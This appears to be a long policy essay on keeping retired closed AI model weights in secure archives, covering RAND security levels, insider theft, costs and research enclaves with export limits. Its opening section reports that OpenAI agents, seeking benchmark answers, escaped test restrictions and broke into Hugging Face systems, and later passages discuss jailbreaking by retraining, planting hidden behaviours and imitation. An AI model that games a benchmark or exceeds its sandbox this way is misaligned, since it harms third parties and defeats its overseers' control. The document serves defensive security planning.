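Hugging Face is the most like an archive of the organisations in these cases. It stores models and datasets for many people and companies, mostly for public download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company didn't yet know whose system it was.

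Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruders were its own models. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) dates the attack to July 9–13. The models were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark OpenAI was running on them.

Hugging Face first said that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. That left open whether the agents had taken any weights, since an intruder can copy a file without changing it. According to a later report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmark. By that account, they took no customer's model weights.

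*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, besides those five datasets, the agents reached an internal database, service credentials, production systems and a small set of code repositories, and that they were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

The agents were searching for benchmark answers and had no evident use for model files, so the case does not show that Hugging Face's defences saved the weights. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the agents could have copied private models if their task had required it. The case shows that intruders can get deep into a large host of model files, but it does not test how well such a host protects those files against someone trying to steal them.

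Hugging Face also differs from some archives. It is a public platform that accepts files from strangers, which an archive of closed weights could refuse to do. Most of what it hosts is free to download, so tampering is a bigger danger to its users than theft. Tampering would also matter to an archive, because altered weights could spoil later experiments without anyone noticing. Guarding against this is fairly easy if the developer and the archive each keep the file's digital fingerprint, so that researchers can check the weights against it before they start.

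Hugging Face, the outside host, detected the intrusion, responded and published a notice before OpenAI, the developer, had identified its own models as the cause. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs that an agent had escaped its test restrictions only over the weekend after the July 16 disclosure. Hugging Face had the advantage of seeing the damage on its own systems, but OpenAI had lost track of what its models were doing on other companies' networks, which casts doubt on the idea that weights are safest with the frontier developer.

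A small archive might not have matched Hugging Face's response. The company has its own security staff and used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week. An archive that keeps library hours might have nobody watching at the weekend.

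The attack is also a reason to doubt that thieves will overlook an obscure archive. According to Forlini, most of the agents' actions failed, but the agents could easily keep trying alternatives. Hugging Face concluded that such tools make long, persistent attacks easier to sustain. An archive that nobody would have bothered to attack by hand may be worth attacking when software can carry out most of the attack.

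### What a developer's own employee can take

An archive's security is fairly compared with that of real developers, which also lose secrets. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

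The material described Google's AI chips, the networking between them and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. The Justice Department's list of stolen secrets doesn't include model weights. Meanwhile, Ding was setting up an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

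Google had far more money for security than any archive is likely to have, and one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, still copied secrets for most of a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he reportedly had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was pitching his venture in China. A large developer has thousands of employees, many of whom need access to sensitive systems. An archive with twelve employees has fewer people who could betray it, though each might have more access.

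Ding's case is better evidence about the theft of know-how than about the theft of weights, because he might not have been able to take a Google model's weights in the same way. Two thousand pages of documents can get lost in a company's normal traffic, but a file of several terabytes is much easier to notice if somebody is monitoring the connection.

The outcome of Ding's case gives a custodian little reason to rely on the law for protection. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out part of the verdict in August. According to NDTV Profit, the judge dismissed the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the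 judge sentenced him on the remaining counts to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range's maximum of six months.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too. He was sentenced more than three years after he finished uploading. If he had taken weights and published them, no verdict could have recovered them. An archive should make researchers sign agreements, but an agreement does very little to stop someone who is willing to accept a year in prison or who lives where the courts can't reach.

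### How well outside custodians have done

Outsiders have a poor record of protecting weights that developers gave them, as LLaMA and Miqu show. The Mythos incident suggests that a contractor's login can also be a weak point. But none of these cases involved an organisation whose main job was to guard one copy of somebody else's weights. Hugging Face comes closest, and it says its intruders took no customer's model. The record is therefore a good reason to reject an archive that hands out files, but a much weaker reason to reject one that keeps them locked up.

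These cases don't allow a fair comparison of theft rates, because the public doesn't know how many outsiders have held closed weights without losing them. Cloud companies, for instance, run closed models on machines they rent to developers. A year without an incident at such a company doesn't make the news, so a list of incidents leaves out most of the evidence in favour of outside custodians.

The list also leaves out thefts that nobody discovered or disclosed. Both weight leaks became known because the leakers posted the files publicly. A spy who copied weights from a developer would keep the theft secret, and the developer might not disclose it even if it found out. If the most skilful thieves concentrate on developers, which hold the newest models, then the public record probably makes developers look safer than they are. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how large this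 bias is.

No purpose-built archive of closed frontier weights has a security record yet, and a useful one would take a long time to build up. Suppose ten archives each operated for three years without a theft, giving 30 archive-years in total. If each archive's true risk were 10% a year, the chance of such a record would be about 4% (0.9³⁰), but at 5% a year it would be about 21%. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 archive-years without a theft, and only if every theft would have been discovered. Depositors will therefore have to judge the first archives by inspecting their defences and paying skilled people to try to break in.

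## Matching an archive's security to the model it holds

A developer that inspects an archive before handing over a model needs to know how strong the archive's defences should be. The usual standard is RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes a system that should stop attackers up to a certain strength, measured roughly by the people, time and money they have.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | What it adds for stored weights |
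|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, a few days and $1,000 | Encryption, and a log of who opened the file |
| SL2 | One capable person with several weeks and $10,000 | Storage only on servers, a log that nobody can edit, and control of stray copies |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | A few centrally managed locations, machines used for nothing else, and restricted interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
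| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Physically separate storage, and hardware that limits how much data can leave |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with years of time, $1 billion and skills ahead of public knowledge | A completely disconnected network, or a tamper-proof device that cannot output the weights |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

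For an archive, the biggest step is from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 doesn't try to stop insiders. As far as anyone knows, the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu already had access to the files. An archive could therefore follow every SL2 recommendation and still be open to this kind of leak.

The limits on outgoing data also need rethinking for an archive. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting outgoing data to about 5% of the size of the weights each year, though it says the right figure needs more research. At that rate, a thief could steal all the weights in twenty years. That is slow for a model that will be out of date in two or three years, but an archive might hold the same file for fifty.

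SL5 limits the data leaving the whole isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month, which suits models of a terabyte or more. GPT-3, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes up about 88 gigabytes, so a thief could remove it within two months if they also got past the people who must approve each removal. An archive should instead set one limit for the whole time it expects to hold a model, based on the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful.

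### Storing weights that nobody is running

RAND wrote its recommendations for five settings: training, research, internal company use, offering the model to the public, and another organisation running the model on its own premises. None of these covers a dormant archive, which stores the weights but rarely or never loads them. Such an archive can skip many of the measures.

A dormant archive has no public users, so it doesn't have to screen questions for attacks or limit how many answers each account can request. It also doesn't need confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them. It needs very little software, which helps because RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the strict review it wants at SL4. RAND's limits on how many people have access are also easy to meet. At SL3, up to 50 people could work directly with the weights on an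 isolated network and up to 20 could copy them, while a dormant archive might need only five.

An archive gains most from isolation. RAND says developers would need new kinds of hardware to serve a model at SL5, but it recommends a completely disconnected network for weights outside production. A dormant archive could use such a network from its first day. Because it serves no customers, it can also stay closed for a month if something breaks.

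Attackers can still get into a disconnected network. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years. One expert told RAND that classified networks had unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year. An archive has to connect something to its drive whenever it accepts a deposit, makes a copy or checks that the file is intact, and each connection gives attackers an opportunity.

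For a university or library, the hardest measures concern people. SL2 requires qualified responders on call at all hours, a service an archive could buy from a contractor. At SL3, besides the two dozen security staff, RAND wants frequent sweeps of the premises for intruders and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. At SL4, the security team grows to about 100, including at least ten people with first-hand experience with state hackers. RAND compares the vetting at this level to the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. It also wants companies to vet their investors, which for a library would presumably mean vetting its donors.

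Some of these numbers suit a large company better than a vault with a dozen employees, which might need fewer guards and analysts. But a university can't claim SL3 just because its vault is offline. That protects the weights from hackers, but not from insiders if the university doesn't screen the people who can open the vault.

One SL5 measure conflicts with preservation. RAND recommends that there be no way to recover a lost encryption key, so losing the key means losing the data for good. An archive exists to make sure somebody can still open the file in fifty years, by which time everyone who set up the key may have retired or died. An archive would therefore have to relax the rule or accept a real chance of losing the model.

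### Why the archive has to match the model

A thief can choose which copy to steal, so weights are only as safe as their least protected copy. Suppose a developer at SL4 gives a copy to an archive at SL2. A gang of ten with $1 million would probably have failed to steal the model from the developer, but it has a much better chance of stealing it from the archive, and so does a single disloyal archivist. The developer's SL4 measures still protect its other models but do little to protect this one.

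RAND's experts estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method against an average technology company at SL1. For attacks that exploit a less secure copy, they gave the most capable criminals or insiders a 40–60% chance and leading state agencies more than 80%. The estimates date from 2024, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. They still suggest that a poorly protected copy is one of the easier routes to the weights.

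An archive should accept a model only if it can provide the level of protection the model needs, which may differ from the level the developer uses. A developer at SL4 may keep a harmless old model behind the same defences as its newest one because that is convenient, but a library storing the old model wouldn't need to copy them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly accept that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its design know-how at level 2. Matching the developer is more dangerous when the developer protects a model too weakly, because the archive will then do the same.

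Matching an archive's security to the model it holds doesn't remove the added risk, because a thief still has two places to try. Matching is also harder at higher security levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance and doesn't certify organisations, so an archive's own claim to be at SL3 doesn't replace a break-in test.

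### An illustration with three tiers

An archive system that followed this rule might have three tiers. The assignments below are only an illustration, and nobody has assessed these models for this purpose.

| Tier | Example model | Custodian | Access for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (SL2) | GPT-3, from 2020 | A university library with contracted security staff | Approved researchers run their own code on the library's machines |
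| Middle (SL3) | A recently withdrawn closed model, slightly ahead of the best open-weight one | A specialist archive with its own security team | Experiments the archive has checked, with a limit on what leaves |
| Upper (SL4 or SL5) | Claude Mythos Preview, after its withdrawal | The developer or a government laboratory | None until somebody reassesses the model |

GPT-3 is in the lower tier because anyone can now download much stronger models, so a leak would probably embarrass OpenAI more than it would endanger the public. Claude Mythos Preview is in the upper tier because of its offensive cyber capabilities. Even the middle tier needs an exception to RAND's rule against third-party access.

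The upper tier has no obvious custodian besides the developer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government fund small, highly secure pilot sites that can run models but not train them. One use would be to house models in an emergency, if they turn out after training to need more protection. The sites could presumably also hold a few retired models, though Nevo doesn't propose this.

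### Where the developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after the Mythos incident in April 2026, estimates that frontier AI companies are at roughly SL3, which would be enough to disrupt organised criminals and insiders but not nation-states. This estimate is a commentator's judgement, not the result of an audit. The contractor's login in the Mythos incident also suggests that a company's peripheral points of access can be less secure than its overall level implies.

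The companies have sometimes committed in writing to less. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties. He also found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was writing about the second versions of their safety frameworks, both from 2025, and later versions may be stricter. Depositors and regulators can hold a company only to what it has promised, though it may do more.

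Work towards SL5 has started. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip providers. The project's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A company could then switch to it within six months of deciding to.

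The draft would keep the most sensitive weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Only approved, signed code could run there, and a physical limit on bandwidth would stop the weights from leaving even if the other defences failed. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private organisation can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Such vetting would probably be harder for a university than for an AI company.

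If the estimate that frontier developers are at SL3 is right, an archive would have to reach SL3 today to be about as hard to steal from, which is difficult for a library but not unrealistic. If developers reach SL5 by 2029, an archive still at SL3 will be two levels behind them. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures such as specially constructed buildings because these take years to put in place. An archive that hopes to hold the most dangerous models of 2029 would need to start planning its building now.

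### What an archive might cost

There seems to be no published budget for an archive of closed weights. The nearest figure is Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That estimate is for enormous facilities for using frontier AI, so it is of very little help in estimating the cost of a vault of drives.

Security staff would probably cost an archive far more than storage. If each security employee costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, RAND's team of two dozen people at SL3 would cost roughly $4.8 million a year, and its team of a hundred at SL4 would cost roughly $20 million. An archive with 50 models would pay about $96,000 per model each year at SL3 and $400,000 at SL4. With only three models, it would pay $1.6 million per model at SL3.

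A long-lived archive would benefit from an endowment to cover these costs. If the endowment earned 3% a year after inflation, it would have to be about $160 million for SL3 and $670 million for SL4. The SL3 figure is roughly twice what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Both figures exclude buildings and the chips needed to run the models, but they may include more staff than a dormant vault needs.

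Renting cloud servers would be cheaper at the lower levels. RAND accepts an ordinary cloud provider's data centre as guarded well enough for SL2. At SL3 the archive would need machines that it doesn't share with other customers, and RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet the requirements for SL4. Several universities could share one SL3 archive to spread the cost, though a larger collection would attract more thieves.

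### How a fixed level weakens

An archive's security level depends on what attackers can do, so it can fall even if the archive changes nothing. If an archive installs SL3 measures in 2026 and never updates them, ordinary criminals will eventually learn to get past them.

Attackers have often exploited software flaws years after they were identified. RAND gives the example of SamSam, a program that criminals used between 2015 and 2018 to lock victims' files for ransom. It relied on flaws identified in 2010–2012 and worked on systems whose owners hadn't installed the fixes. The public may also learn about a new form of attack long after some specialists do. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, by 1974, but the public heard of it only in the late 1980s.

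AI will probably speed this up. Nevo expects it to strengthen attackers with few resources, and warns that they can adopt a new tool while defenders are still evaluating and approving it. Software like the agents that broke into Hugging Face can cheaply supply much of the labour and persistence that RAND's scale measures in people and months.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a given attack halves every two years. An operation that costs $10 million today would cost $1 million in just under seven years, so a gang with the budget assumed at SL3 could then afford an attack that now takes an SL4 attacker. If the cost halves every five years, this takes about 17 years, and both are short periods for an archive. The calculation leaves out advantages that money can't easily buy, such as a state's power to intercept communications, so it probably exaggerates how fast criminals would catch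 up.

Some security measures last longer than others. A system connected to the internet needs constant updates, while a disconnected drive behind a good lock may stay secure for many years. Bribery doesn't depend on new technology, so an archivist in 2060 may be as easy to bribe as one today.

The model's need for protection will usually fall as the archive's defences age. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, it hardly matters that an archive built to SL3 now meets only SL2. For most retired models this will probably happen before the defences become seriously outdated, but nobody can guarantee it for a particular model. A deposit agreement should therefore name the kind of attacker the archive must stop and require regular break-in tests by outsiders, because a fixed list of measures from 2026 would gradually become outdated. The agreement should also say who pays for improvements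 and whether the archive must return or destroy its copy if it fails a test.

### The case against several tiers

If an archive system has several security tiers, its staff must assign each model to one, and they will sometimes choose wrongly. If the system holds 50 models and each has a 5% chance of being placed in too low a tier, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 92%, and even at 2% per model it is about 64%. Placing a model too high inconveniences researchers but can be corrected later, while weights stolen because a model was placed too low can't be recovered.

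The people involved would also have reasons to push for the wrong tier. Researchers would want a lower tier because it gives them better access, and the archive might agree because it is cheaper. The developer might want a higher one to protect commercial secrets. RAND suggests strong protection by default for potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. A tiered system could start every model in a high tier and move it down only after an assessment, but each move would require transferring the weights again and then deleting the higher tier's copy.

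A breach of one tier could also spread to another. RAND describes an attack on the Sands hotel company in which hackers broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior engineer's login there and used it to get into the rest of the network. The same thing could happen if one administrator looked after both the GPT-3 tier and the Mythos tier. Preventing it would require separate networks, logins and probably staff, which would remove much of the saving from running the tiers together.

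A single SL4 archive for every model would avoid sorting them, but it would be expensive and would make GPT-3 needlessly hard to study. A first archive would probably do better with one modest level of security and a strict admission rule. Its staff would still have to decide whether to admit each model, but only once, and they could refuse any doubtful case and leave the weights with the developer.

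## Letting researchers use archived weights without taking them away

An archive that has accepted a closed model still has to decide how researchers will use it. When Meta sent LLaMA's weights to approved applicants, somebody leaked them within about a week. The main alternative to sending out copies is a research enclave, a controlled environment where researchers run their code on the weights without ever receiving a copy. Only checked results leave the enclave.

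Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. Publishing a model but withholding part of its software is much less effective. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the code that produces its text, because the text was often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot. Shevlane suggests that academics could instead test the internals of a private model without receiving a copy.

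### How an experiment would run

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a retired model represents true and false statements differently inside, whatever it writes in its answers. In an enclave, the experiment might go like this:

1. She applies, giving her identity, her institution and a description of the experiment. The archive checks these and opens an account that expires when the project ends.
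2. She writes her code on her own computer and tries it out on a small open-weight model.
3. She submits the code, and the archive checks that it does only what the experiment requires.
4. The archive runs the code on the machines that hold the weights, which have no internet connection.
5. The system logs who ran what, when they ran it and how much data they saved.
6. A reviewer checks the size and content of the results. A chart and a table of accuracy scores would pass, but a ten-gigabyte file of unexplained numbers would not.
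7. The archive releases the approved results, deletes the working files and keeps the code so that somebody else can repeat the experiment.

Vetting is probably the weakest of these protections, because it would be unlikely to catch someone who leaks out of conviction. But in an enclave that person has no file to leak, and the later steps work the same way even if the archive misjudged her.

### A precedent from health records and one from AI

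Medical researchers already work like this. OpenSAFELY, a platform that a University of Oxford team and its partners launched in 2020, lets researchers analyse family doctors' patient records in England without seeing them. Researchers write their code against dummy data, and the platform runs it inside the data centres of the companies that already store the records. A public log lists the jobs, and trained staff check the results before release. One early study used the platform to look for risk factors for death from Covid-19 among about 17 million adults.

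OpenSAFELY shows that outsiders can do important research on data they never hold. It is less informative about theft, because a small leak of patient data is more dangerous than a small leak of weights. A single patient's record can do harm, so health-data staff worry about very small numbers in a table, whereas a few megabytes of a large model's weights are useless to almost anyone. Limiting the volume of outgoing data therefore protects weights much better than it protects patients' privacy. But a model can also write dangerous text, a risk that tables of hospital admissions don't pose.

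The closest precedent in AI is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service for American researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight software library, which turns it into a graph that lists mathematical operations and the points where they connect to the model. NDIF runs the graph on a model it has already loaded and sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving.

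In one example, the researcher increases three neurons (individual values inside the network) in a Llama model with eight billion weights. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes three lines of code, and the researcher needs to receive only the predicted word.

The graph could also help with security, since a list of operations is probably easier to check than an arbitrary program. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast it with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that lets researchers run any code on a hosted model. That freedom makes it unsafe for users to share a running copy of the model, so each Garçon user needs a separate one, which is expensive, while several NDIF users can share a single copy.

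NDIF is open for use, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among its models. That model takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so the method works for models of a realistic size. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or collaborator.

But NDIF hosts only open models, so nobody has a reason to steal from it, and its record is very little evidence of how well an enclave would resist theft. Two of its features would need to change for closed weights. Users work on a copy of the model's parameters, which stops one researcher from spoiling another's experiment, but an archive would also have to stop users from saving that copy. Users also have to download a "meta version" of the model first, which is in effect an outline of its structure without the weights, and a developer may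 consider that structure secret too.

There seems to be no precedent for the complete arrangement. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider shows outsiders its internal states. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe companies could adopt their system while keeping the weights secret. That is plausible, but an archive would be among the first to try it.

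### Three levels of access

Different experiments need different amounts of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities, mostly before its release. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The last column applies the levels to experiments on archived models.

| Level | What the researcher gets | Experiments this allows |
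|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Text answers and the model's written reasoning, with safety filters on or off, from the final model, earlier training versions and a version without refusal training | Repeating the 2023 prime-number test; comparing the answers of two old models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | The probabilities of the words the model produces, control over how it picks them, and fine-tuning (further training) on the researcher's own data | Measuring how confident the model is in a diagnosis; finding out whether a little training brings back a missing ability |
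| AL3 (white-box) | Activations and gradients, which the researcher can also change, and fine-tuning towards a goal she defines | Looking for an internal difference between true and false statements; changing internal values to see what they cause; looking for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose |

AL1 would be enough for most replications of published work, because most outsiders had only text answers to begin with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical even of third-party evaluations. A developer could offer AL1 without an archive, so the main reason to keep an extra copy is to allow experiments that need AL2 or AL3.

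The levels also cover information and time. At AL3, an evaluator would receive a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports. An archive can supply these only if the developer deposits them. The same is true of model versions saved during training, which Michaelov and colleagues say some research on training data may require.

An archive could give researchers more time than a developer preparing a launch could. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A retired model has no upcoming release date, and it won't change during the study.

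### Which risks grow with deeper access

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and that existing safeguards can probably handle any that remain. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a more detailed assessment, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and was supported by Google. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to seven risks and to weaponisation, which Hurel and colleagues treat as a possible outcome of those risks.

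A rating of "high" means the access is a primary way of carrying out the attack, "medium" means it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for three of the kinds of access they consider. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals | One proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
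| Model theft, including imitation from outputs | Medium | High | Medium | An environment that exports no data |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – | Reviewing patterns in the questions |
| Model manipulation, such as planting a hidden behaviour | – | – | High | None listed separately |
| Jailbreak: getting past the model's safety training | High | Medium | High | Isolated fine-tuning |
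| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Security training |
| Credential compromise: theft of a login | Medium | Medium | Medium | Hardware security keys |
| Access persistence: access that outlasts its permission | Medium | – | High | Logins that expire automatically |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High | Vetting of outside users |

The danger doesn't rise steadily from left to right. For theft, read access to the internals is the most serious, because anyone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest overall, since it lets somebody tamper with the model. They call the ratings indicative. A white-box researcher would usually have all three kinds of access at once, so an archive should plan for the highest rating in each row.

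An archive can deal with manipulation more easily than a developer can. If somebody corrupts a commercial model, every later user gets the corrupted version. An archive can give each experiment a temporary copy, delete it afterwards and check the master file against its digital fingerprint. A researcher could then retrain the model as drastically as she liked without affecting the version the next person receives.

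Logins need more attention in an archive than in a short evaluation, because an archive that serves researchers for decades will build up hundreds of old accounts, many belonging to people who have changed jobs. Hurel and colleagues describe an attack reported in August 2025, in which thieves stole access tokens for a chatbot made by Salesloft and used them to take large volumes of data from Salesforce customers. In a well-built enclave, someone with a stolen login could run experiments and export small results but couldn't download the model.

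Many of the proposed controls are procedures or contract terms. Hurel and colleagues suggest logging and reviewing sessions, limiting access to what the evaluation needs, and requiring outside users to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. They assign most of these controls jointly to the developer and the evaluator. With an archive in between, the deposit agreement would have to set out which of the three organisations does what, because otherwise each may assume that another is reviewing the logs.

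### Limiting how much can leave

A cap on outgoing data is the protection that depends least on anyone's judgement. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed such a cap for closed models that outsiders study through NDIF. If legitimate experiments need only small downloads, the host can set the limit so low that stealing a very large model would take many months or years, even with the combined bandwidth of all users, and a vigilant host would very probably notice.

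A model with a trillion weights at 16-bit precision fills 2 terabytes. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 5.5 years at 1 gigabyte a day. Compressing it to 4 bits per weight cuts these times to a quarter.

| Limit on outgoing data | 2-terabyte original | 500-gigabyte compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a day for each of 100 researchers | 20 days | 5 days |
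| 1 gigabyte a day for everyone together | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |

The middle row shows why the limit has to apply to the whole archive. If each account could export a gigabyte a day, a thief who controlled a hundred accounts could take the compressed model in a working week. Even under the shared limit, a patient thief could take it in under two years, so the archive also needs to cap the total exported over the whole time it holds the model.

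That total might be 25 gigabytes, a twentieth of the size of the compressed copy. If an average result takes up 10 megabytes, that is enough for 2,500 experiments. The 25-gigabyte limit is arbitrary, and a popular model might need a higher one. But a thief who used all 25 gigabytes would have only a small fraction of the weights.

A cap on output is useful even if reviewers read every result, because it limits the loss when they miss a theft. A clever thief could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary data, such as a table of measurements, and few reviewers could tell the difference.

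### What the limit costs researchers

Export limits are hardest on researchers who study a model's internals, because activations take up a lot of space. The largest GPT-3 model has activations 12,288 numbers wide, which at two bytes per number is 24,576 bytes for every token at every layer. A million tokens, or about 750,000 words, therefore produce about 25 gigabytes at a single layer, so one researcher's raw data would use up the whole allowance in the example. Saving the activations from all 96 layers would take about 2.4 terabytes, nearly seven times the size of the model.

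The analysis therefore has to run inside the enclave. This works well for the study of true and false statements. The researcher could train a probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to predict whether a statement is true. The probe needs one number for each position in the activations, so it takes up about 25 kilobytes, a millionth of the data used to train it. She could take the probe and her accuracy scores home.

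Some legitimate results are much larger. Researchers often break activations down into recognisable features. A tool that does this with 100,000 features for a model of GPT-3's width needs one set of numbers to detect the features and another to rebuild the activations, which together take up about 4.9 gigabytes. An archive would have to keep the tool inside and let other researchers use it there. This is inconvenient for its maker, who can't publish it in the usual way.

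Running the analysis beside the weights can also be faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that sends a model's internal values to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. NDIF was significantly faster at such experiments because it did the work on the server and returned only the final measurements.

The archive would have to provide enough computing power and up-to-date software for all this. Doing so conflicts with strict security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities with one-way data links to defend against the most capable states, but acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software make them less suitable for general use. A researcher whose new method needs a new software library might wait months for approval.

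Many researchers would still gain more than they lost if they could use archived weights but not take them away. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on model internals and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models with quite weak scores on a standard knowledge test, even though better open models existed. They suggest that hardware and engineering were part of the reason. Bau notes that a trillion-weight model needs several terabytes of chip memory, which means many academics couldn't run one even if they had the file.

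### What small files can still carry

An export limit protects the weights, but someone can still learn a lot from a few megabytes of a model's output. For example, they could train another model on its answers, which is known as imitation or distillation. Hurel and colleagues count this as a form of theft and cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied OpenAI's models this way, using large numbers of automated queries.

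A million 500-word answers take up about 3 gigabytes, so an export limit of one gigabyte a day would let them all out in three days. It is safer to limit the number of answers per project, watch for unusual patterns in the questions and keep full transcripts inside the enclave. Many studies need to export only the scores and a few sample answers.

The risk of imitation is a fairly weak objection to archiving an old commercial model. An imitation is only approximate, and anyone who wanted one could have queried the model for years while it was on sale. A company that wants to catch up would also rather imitate a newer model. The objection is stronger if the archive gives out probabilities or activations that were never public, because an imitator could learn more from each answer with them.

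Charnock and colleagues warn that researchers can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and that with white-box access they might even recover some of its weights. Anyone who reconstructed the weights inside the enclave would still need to get them past the export limit, but a short note with a few facts about an architecture the developer still uses could be small enough to pass.

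Dangerous text is a more serious problem. A researcher who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals and ask it for help with a weapon, and the answer might fit on a single page. Reviewers would need enough expertise to recognise such an answer, and a librarian may not have it. Hurel and colleagues propose that outside users report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. That would help when honest users discover them, but to guard against malicious users, the archive would do better to withhold retraining or all access to the model.

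People might also use unsecured older models to get past the safeguards of newer ones, a possibility raised in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024). If this works, an attacker might need only a few lines of text from the older model. An archive could give the developer a short period to fix such a weakness before the researcher publishes it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

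Limits on researchers do not stop an administrator from carrying a drive out of the building. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even from the machine's operator might protect against this.

### Who decides which experiments run

The enclave also lets the archive block research that someone with a downloaded model could do without permission. The archive can turn down an experiment, delay its results or leave an application unanswered for a year, and the developer may be able to do the same through the deposit agreement. Research that might embarrass the developer is especially vulnerable, such as a study of whether a retired model had a fault that the company denied.

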